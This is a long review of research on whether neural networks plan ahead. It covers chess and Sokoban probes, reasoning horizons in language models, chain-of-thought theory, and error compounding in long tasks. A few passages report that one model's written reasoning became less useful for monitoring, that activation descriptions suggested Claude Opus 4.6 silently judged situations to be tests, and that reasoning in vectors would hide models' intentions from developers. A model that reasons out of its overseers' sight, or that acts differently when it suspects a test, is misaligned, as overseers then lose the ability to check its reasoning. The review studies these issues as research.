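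The network seems to work out some of the consequences too. Some of its components pass information only between squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook components from passing on information about the rook's arrival, and they did the same for other pieces. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the components for a different piece had little effect. Another component often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's, where the network needs it to decide.

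The probe imitated that last component. For each square y, it computed a score

(U hᵧ) · (V h₁)

where hᵧ is the list of activations for that square, h₁ is the list for the first move's destination, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score was the third move's real destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Leela's network runs every position through the same 15 layers, so it can't run longer on a hard one. The nearest equivalent to giving it more time is comparing earlier layers with later ones. The probe's accuracy mostly rose from one layer to the next and peaked after layer 12, which is consistent with the network working out the line of moves gradually.

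Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles to make look-ahead likely, keeping the 22,500 out of 900,000 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original puzzles was 47%. The results were weaker when the squares differed. The study therefore shows that the network can look ahead in some sharp positions, but not how often it does. It also followed only one line of play per puzzle.

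*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles the network gets wrong, and argues that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. If so, a network may represent the winning line and still play the move that usually works in similar positions.

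### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game with a model-free method. Unlike MuZero, the agent had no separate network for predicting the effects of actions and no search procedure. Yet agents of this type have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

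The researchers guessed that the agent might store its plan on the grid itself, and trained linear probes to answer two questions about every square:

- Will the agent step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction?
- Will it push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction?

Each probe received only the 32 activations for its own square, yet it did far better than a similar probe given the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to extend several of these paths at a time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, it started with the obvious route and dropped it after finding it was blocked.

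To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations so that squares on the short route read as "never", and to steer the agent towards the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using randomly generated probes.

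| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | With random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The board stayed the same, so a fixed response to it can't explain the change of route. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the whole decoded plan shifted to the long route after the edit.

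This agent can also use extra time. It does three rounds of computation before each step, so when the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps of a level, it got 15 extra rounds. The decoded plan became more accurate over these rounds. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same stage as the probes began to find plans. An agent that only reacted to the board would be unlikely to benefit from standing still.

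"Model-free" therefore describes the agent's training better than it describes what the agent learned. The agent was never trained to predict the results of its actions, but it learned to represent where the boxes would go. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes from individual levels in which the agent seems to change its plan. The network's layout also matches the grid, which makes plans of this kind easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

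### How far ahead a model looks while it reasons

A rhyme or a checkmate is a definite target a few steps away. A language model's written reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, and it is less clear whether the model represents where that reasoning is heading. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such a representation in 12 tasks, from counting digits to general knowledge.

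For each layer of a model, they trained a small network that takes the activations at one token of the reasoning and predicts one of the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer. They used Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks. The smaller model reasoned more briefly and decisively, and they expected it to show about the most planning that such tasks would produce.

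One task, Parity, asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models counted through the sequence in writing. These are the probabilities that the probe gave to the correct answer, where 0.5 is a guess:

| Point in the reasoning | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
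| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In a second task, Cycle, the model is given a list of links that form either one ring or two, and has to determine whether two points are in the same ring. Again, the probe did no better than guessing until the model had written out a complete path or ring. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" horizon and mostly work out the next step from the current one.

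Parity is a strict test, however, because the model would have had to finish the count silently before writing it down. Someone counting red cars in a car park has a plan, but can't tell halfway through whether the total will be odd. The result is good evidence that the written reasoning wasn't a report of a finished calculation, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model had a plan for how to proceed.

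The other two predictions, of upcoming tokens and of the reasoning's length, bear on that more directly. For the next two tokens, the true token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time. Accuracy declined after that, except in tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probes also predicted length poorly in most tasks. They did well on Parity, but only because a longer sequence takes longer to count. In Cycle, the length depends on the path between the two points, and the early activations held little information about it.

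On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so they seem to reflect a rough guess more than a completed plan. Skipping the written reasoning when the early signal was very confident still let Qwen3-32B answer 16% of the common-sense questions directly. Across all 12 tasks, this method lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, and it never skipped the reasoning on Parity.

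These results are compatible with the rhyme experiment, since both suggest that models represent a little of what they will write later. But the two methods could also give different results on the same model. Claude's plan for a rhyme was visible only at the line break, and averaging over every token in a long piece of reasoning could hide a plan that the model represents at only a few of them.

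### Problems solved with no written steps

Researchers can also test how much a model can do internally by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that the models did little better than guessing on the Parity and Cycle tasks when tested this way.

Lindsey and colleagues found a short chain of reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and its activations included features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state and used it to find the capital, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

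In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured this ability by how long people would take to solve the same problems. He gave models maths problems and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a competition for strong American school students about three and a half minutes. The time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

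Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring the model than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may solve a problem silently by recognising its type or combining several shortcuts, rather than by planning. But the improvement in newer models is a reason not to assume that the short horizon Xu and colleagues found in two much smaller models also holds for the strongest ones.

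### Selected prompts and small networks

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their second network reproduces Claude imperfectly, and their method takes as given how the model moves information between tokens. They describe their published examples as a biased sample and present them as existence proofs. The rhyme experiment is a convincing existence proof because the edits to Claude itself worked, but it can't show how often a model looks ahead when it writes a program or runs a business.

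A full account of a network's mechanisms would answer that, but researchers are a long way from having one. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes attempts by the Alignment Research Center to understand tiny networks completely. The largest network that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Leela's network has 109 million. At that size, researchers can show that a representation of a future move affects the output, but they can't list everything else that affects it.

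Two leading teams have turned away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, tracing a plan through a large model should become easier, but researchers would still have to show how the neurons work together to produce it.

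Another approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model took some situations to be tests without saying so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

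This method appeals to planning researchers because they don't have to guess in advance what a plan looks like, as Bush and colleagues had to with their arrows. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to reconstruct the activation, not directly for being true. If a description mentions a step the model hasn't taken yet, researchers still need to edit the corresponding activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

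## Whether written reasoning counts as an internal representation

In Xu and colleagues' counting task, a probe could not recover the answer from the models' activations until the models had written as far as the last digit. The models seem to have worked out the answer in writing. If they needed the writing to do so, and if text a model writes for itself can count as part of the system, then a search only inside the network would miss some constructed representations.

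### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

A model that writes out the row after every swap needs only the latest row and the next swap to write the next line. The work per line doesn't grow with the number of swaps, and the model runs a forward pass for every token. *Show Your Work* (2021) called this kind of writing a scratchpad and reported that it helped models with long addition and working out what Python programs do.

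A model that has to answer immediately must work out the result of the swaps using a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the swaps one by one. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence would still need more rounds than the model has layers.

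Not every long problem has this difficulty. The order of the swaps matters with cups, but to find out whether a light that starts off is on after 1,000 flips of its switch, it is enough to count the flips in any order and check whether the total is odd.

### What the theorems say

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that can solve them. The classes that matter here all limit the number of gates to a polynomial in the input length n:

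- AC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ circuits have at most two inputs per gate, but their depth can grow in proportion to log n.
- P/poly circuits can have any depth.

For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, Li and colleagues prove the following:

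| Written steps | Bits of precision | Problems the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From none to about log n | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| From none to about log n | About log n (fixed-point numbers) | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Fixed | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Fixed | Exactly the problems in P/poly |

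In the proof for long chains, the transformer simulates a circuit one gate at a time. Each written token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two values it needs and computes the next gate. Writing a value down makes it an input again, so all the layers can process it. Very short chains don't help because so few different ones are possible. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 sequences, so a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

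Whether a transformer provably needs writing to track the cups depends on its numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits it does, because the cup problem is not in AC⁰. With precision that grows like log n, the proof assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a problem about rearranging five objects (the smallest number for which this works), so if the two classes differ, the cups lie outside TC⁰. Most theorists expect them to differ, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) treats this as an assumption. If the classes were equal, a wide enough transformer could track the cups in a single pass, because Li and colleagues prove that such transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰.

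A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But the extra power comes from added depth, and writing is only one way to get it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that making a fixed-depth transformer wider is not a practical way past TC⁰, while letting the number of layers grow like log n probably is. Recurrent networks add depth by carrying a running state from token to token, and in theory one version of Gated DeltaNet can track the cups without writing anything.

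These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do as inputs get longer and longer, and they allow different weights for each input length. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail, or show that training will find the right weights. So Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. Only the models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved it well. These arrangements might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same arrangements without getting them back as input. That group did much worse.

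An older experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation. They had a model write a row of dots about as long as the reasoning it would have needed, and the model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra passes but carried no results from one pass to the next.

Written steps make the cup problem solvable in principle, but models don't solve it reliably. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested current Gemini, Claude and GPT models on four kinds of problem, the hardest of which involves swapping the values of two variables in a program. The models did well when the program only set variables to new values. When it included swaps, their accuracy fell as the series of steps got longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems. The drop could come from the limits on a single pass or from errors that build up in long written chains.

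### Otto's notebook

The row "C E B D A" appears nowhere in the list of swaps, so the model has built a representation of something absent from its original input. It's less clear that this representation is inside the system. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked the same question about people. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

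The philosopher Brie Gertler lays out the argument in steps in *The Narrow Mind*. The argument uses the notion of a standing belief, a belief that a person has without currently thinking about it.

1. The notebook's entries do the same work in producing Otto's behaviour as standing beliefs in his brain do.
2. The standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. If something does the same work as one of a person's mental states, it is one too.
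4. So the entries are among Otto's mental states.
5. Something that contains a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind, which therefore extends beyond his body.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them, and Gertler rejects the second. The notebook affects what Otto does only when he reads it and forms a conscious belief, and she thinks the same is true of standing beliefs in the brain. She holds that only currently active states are mental in the full sense. Otherwise, if Otto and a twin shared one notebook, they would literally share some of their beliefs.

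Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that the notebook and the brain don't do the same kind of work. Human memory follows psychological laws that notebooks don't, and written words mean something only by social convention, whereas they hold that cognitive states must involve meaning that doesn't depend on convention. They also accuse Clark of wrongly inferring that a thing is part of a thinker because it is closely coupled to the thinker. A nerve, for example, can control a muscle without being part of it. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, replies that the argument depends on the similar roles of notebook and memory, not on coupling alone. He thinks the strongest objection is that perception and action mark the edges of the mind, so the notebook lies outside Otto's mind because he has to look at it, whatever role it plays. Chalmers doesn't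 think this is decisive, because the notebook explains Otto's behaviour in much the way a memory would.

A chain of thought is more like long multiplication on paper than like an address in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers discuss both, and their main example of the first kind is the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and good evidence suggests that players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers count rotating the shape on screen as part of the player's thinking. A model that writes a row of cups to compute the next row is doing something similar.

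Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. He consults it constantly, can access it easily, trusts what it contains without checking, and put the information there because he had accepted it. Written reasoning has the first two features as long as the harness keeps it in the prompt. It has the other two only in part, because models sometimes correct their own earlier lines and a developer can insert a line the model never wrote.

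Gertler's objection and the objection about borrowed meaning apply to a chain of thought much as they do to Otto's notebook. The objection about perception is harder to apply. The model receives its own tokens as input, much as Otto sees his notes, but later passes can also use the activations from the pass that produced each token. It is as if Otto opened his notebook and recovered part of the state of mind he was in when he wrote the entry.

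Written reasoning is probably best treated as internal to the whole run but not to a single forward pass. On this view, the row of cups is a constructed representation if the system's behaviour depends on it, whether or not the run counts as a mind.

### Whether the words do the work

A model might write "8 apples" and then use the 8, or it might have already settled on 8, making the sentence a by-product. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes these as two causal structures, one where the answer depends on the step and one where the text before the step already determines both the step and the answer.

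Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes that a girl with five apples buys three more, which makes eight. The researchers change this to seven more, which makes twelve, and let the model continue. It may ignore the change and still use eight, notice the mistake and correct it, or use twelve. Only the last clearly shows that the altered words affected the answer. The paper concludes that task difficulty affects how much the steps matter. This fits the theory, because a model can add five and three in a single pass but probably can't track a thousand swaps in one.

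Changing one step can also make the text look less important than it is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often still reached the right answer after an important step was altered or deleted, because other steps contained enough information to recover it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), the researchers address this by adding small random errors to the numbers in a step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with errors in those too. They cut the reasoning short with the words "The final result is" and check the answer the model gives. They call a step "decorative" if changing it has little effect on the answer.

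*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the text of a reasoning step that had seemed unnecessary with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement lowered accuracy by 2.0 points at a neighbouring step and by 2.1 at a random step. The model evidently made more use of some steps than others, but it could mostly do without any single one of the ordinary steps too.

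It is hard to tell from a reasoning step's wording how much it affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on a competition geometry problem. The researchers had a model restart many times from various points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. Steps 220 and 305 both look like self-checking, but step 305 raised the probability of that answer by 0.42, while step 220 had no comparable effect. The study also found that larger models and "thinking" modes do better mainly because they already lean strongly towards an answer before the first step, and less because they discover it while reasoning.

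Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely the model was to give each answer after each reasoning step. Its guesses usually changed for a while and then settled, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping once the answer had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

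The steps after that point may still serve as checks. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has not changed their answer, but the second addition would have mattered if the first had been wrong. A measure based on runs where the check confirms the answer does not capture this benefit. To find out whether the later steps check anything, researchers would have to plant an error before them and see whether the model catches it.

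In these experiments, some written steps change the answer and many don't, which rules out both simple views. A model is most likely to be relying on the text where it fails without it, as the small transformers did with five objects. Changing row 500 of a 1,000-row solution to the cups problem would be a cleaner test. If the model relies on its writing, it should carry the change through to the last row, because it has no easy way to recover the true arrangement.

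### Reasoning in vectors

A written token carries far less information than a model's activations can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Whatever the token doesn't capture is missing from the input to the next pass, although later passes can still read the stored activations layer by layer.

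Some researchers have therefore trained models to reason without choosing words. In a method called Coconut, the model runs as usual, but instead of turning its final activations hₜ into a token, the software feeds them back as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the step as

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where e is the next input and g either leaves the activations alone or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words. Coconut's training begins with ordinary written reasoning and replaces it with vectors a piece at a time. A related method, CODI, trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which the model reasons in discrete tokens that aren't ordinary words.

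A vector might represent several continuations at once, because it doesn't commit the model to one. A solver that could move either of two blocks first has to choose one when it writes a sentence, but a vector could in principle keep both options open, which would amount to breadth-first search. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, treats Coconut as having demonstrated this. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* warns against treating a pattern in the vectors as an account of how the model reasons, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues from a causal study of chess that the trained weights, not the latent steps, account for the model's performance there. As with words, settling the question requires intervention. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) alters the vectors and checks whether the output changes predictably.

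The case for counting vectors as internal is stronger than the case for text. No convention sets what vectors mean, so the objection about borrowed meaning has less force. They also resemble a case of Clark's that Chalmers discusses, in which a woman called Diva loses the ability to divide numbers and doctors restore it with a silicon circuit outside her head, wired to her brain. Even Adams and Aizawa accept that such a circuit could be part of her thinking. But people can't read the vectors, so if models reasoned in them instead of text, developers would lose a way of seeing what a model is about to do.

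### Agents that write down what they expect

The cup problem concerns the present state of something, whereas planning requires representing states that haven't happened. An agent could write those down too. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 2 billion parameters to do so before each action. The model writes a prediction of what will happen, a few keywords, an assessment, and a level of confidence that the plan will succeed. This confidence is a written counterpart of the value Q(s, a) in Q-learning.

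One training example asks when the co-founder of a Russian clown theatre was born. The forecast, written before the first search and given 95% confidence, is that the agent will have to find the co-founder's name and then look up a birth year.

The simple approach is to fine-tune a model on examples like this one. Zhang and colleagues found that it learned the form but not the skill. It produced plausible forecasts that were often poorly connected to what happened next, and its average score on seven sets of search questions was slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 37.4% against 38.2%. They call this the "format-capability gap", and think it arises because late training is good at bringing out abilities a model already has and bad at adding new ones. Their remedy has three stages:

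1. Before fine-tuning, they continued the model's general training on a large collection of agents' past work. Another language model, which could see how each task had turned out, inserted forecasts at various points. It had to describe the coming steps without giving away the facts the agent would find. Learning to predict these passages meant learning to predict roughly how tasks unfold.
2. They then fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
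3. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, keywords that later turned up in the work, and accurate confidence.

The reward for confidence q is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is 90% confident gets 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. If it is wrong but only 20% confident, it loses just 0.04.

The table gives average scores. The maths scores are averaged over 30 attempts at each problem from three years of a competition for American school students.

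| Earlier training | Writes forecasts | Search, before reinforcement learning | Search, after | Maths, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 38.2% | 46.1% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 37.4% | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| With forecasts | No | 39.9% | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| With forecasts | Yes | 41.8% | 49.1% | 28.4% |
| With forecasts | Yes, with rewards for good ones | – | 50.6% | 29.5% |

The best competing method on search scored 48.7%, and a different method was best on maths, with 28.6%. The gain on search is fairly convincing, but the gain on maths is small. The third row is the most informative, because early training on forecasts didn't improve the final score when the agent wrote no forecasts, so writing them seems to help. This agrees with Men and colleagues' finding that models plan better when they write out the state each action would produce.

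The evidence that the forecasts became accurate is weaker. In the clown example, the keywords are "information", "retrieval", "co-founder", "Litsedei" and "theatre". The last two come from the question, and the first two would suit almost any search, so an agent could get much of the keyword reward without predicting anything. Better scores also don't show that the agent chooses its actions because of what it forecasts. A direct test would be to replace a forecast with a false one and see whether the next action changes to match. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their agent can reason fully about what-if questions. It imagines one future for the plan it already has, whereas MuZero compares hundreds of continuations before it moves.

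## Why long chains of dependent steps fail

In a long task, later steps often rely on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the chance of success falls to s after

n = ln s / ln p

steps. With 99% accuracy per step, the odds are even at about 69 steps. With 99.9%, they are even at about 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula is harsh on anyone who needs reliability, though. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 90% chance of success only on tasks of up to ten steps.

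Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that it assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction. Real agents often break both assumptions. A programming agent that runs tests after every change will notice many of its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the task length at which it has even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 693. The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent like this and overestimates that of an agent whose mistakes lead to more mistakes.

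### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

The first experiments tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This decline wasn't just old errors carried forward, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

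To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier total was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the prompt explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong totals into the record. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training on prediction, because a text with many errors is likely to continue with more. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but mistakes in the record still lowered their accuracy.

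When the Qwen3 models used written reasoning, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to succeed at the task rather than to produce likely text. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was missing from the prompt, so they approached each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't use written reasoning.

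The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

Sums are easier, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas it can't reorder the cup swaps. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow changes to a situation. Accuracy again fell as the number of changes grew. It improved when the test skipped the early changes and started from the more complicated situation they would have produced, so the complexity of the situation alone doesn't explain the decline.

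### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as the number of pieces n grows:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.
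- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding into a single empty space or jumping over each other. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World is the familiar problem of rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, versions without written reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well under their length limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee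 and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

Compounding error alone would produce a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
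| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost zero | 2% |

A sudden drop in the number of puzzles solved therefore doesn't require a sudden drop in ability.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the design of the experiments. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, over the 64,000-token limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

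In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still held, because the models had mostly failed on much smaller puzzles. In River Crossing, the collapse began at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the Hanoi collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. But this doesn't explain why, with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255.

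Lawsen's programs do show that the models had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The fact that supplying the algorithm didn't help also shows this, because a model gains nothing from reading a method it already has. On this puzzle, the problem seems to have been carrying out a long plan, as in Sinha and colleagues' sums.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate wouldn't predict. Its River Crossing solutions went wrong after about four moves, too early for compounding to matter much. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer examples of that puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro and suggests that a model may reason less on hard puzzles because it in effect gives up when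 a task looks too long to finish.

### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, a small model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, in a system called MAKER. For every move, the system does the following:

1. It gives the model the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions.
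2. It repeats the same call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because the model is often confused when it writes one.
4. It passes the winning move and positions to the next call, which sees nothing else of the history.

Suppose a single call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other. An answer that has to lead by k votes is then right with probability

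1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each call is 99.9% accurate, the chance of making a million correct moves is practically zero without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

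Voting works if the calls rarely make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs had no errors in common. But on the full puzzle, a few positions were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Throwing away suspicious answers, such as unusually long ones, helped with these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

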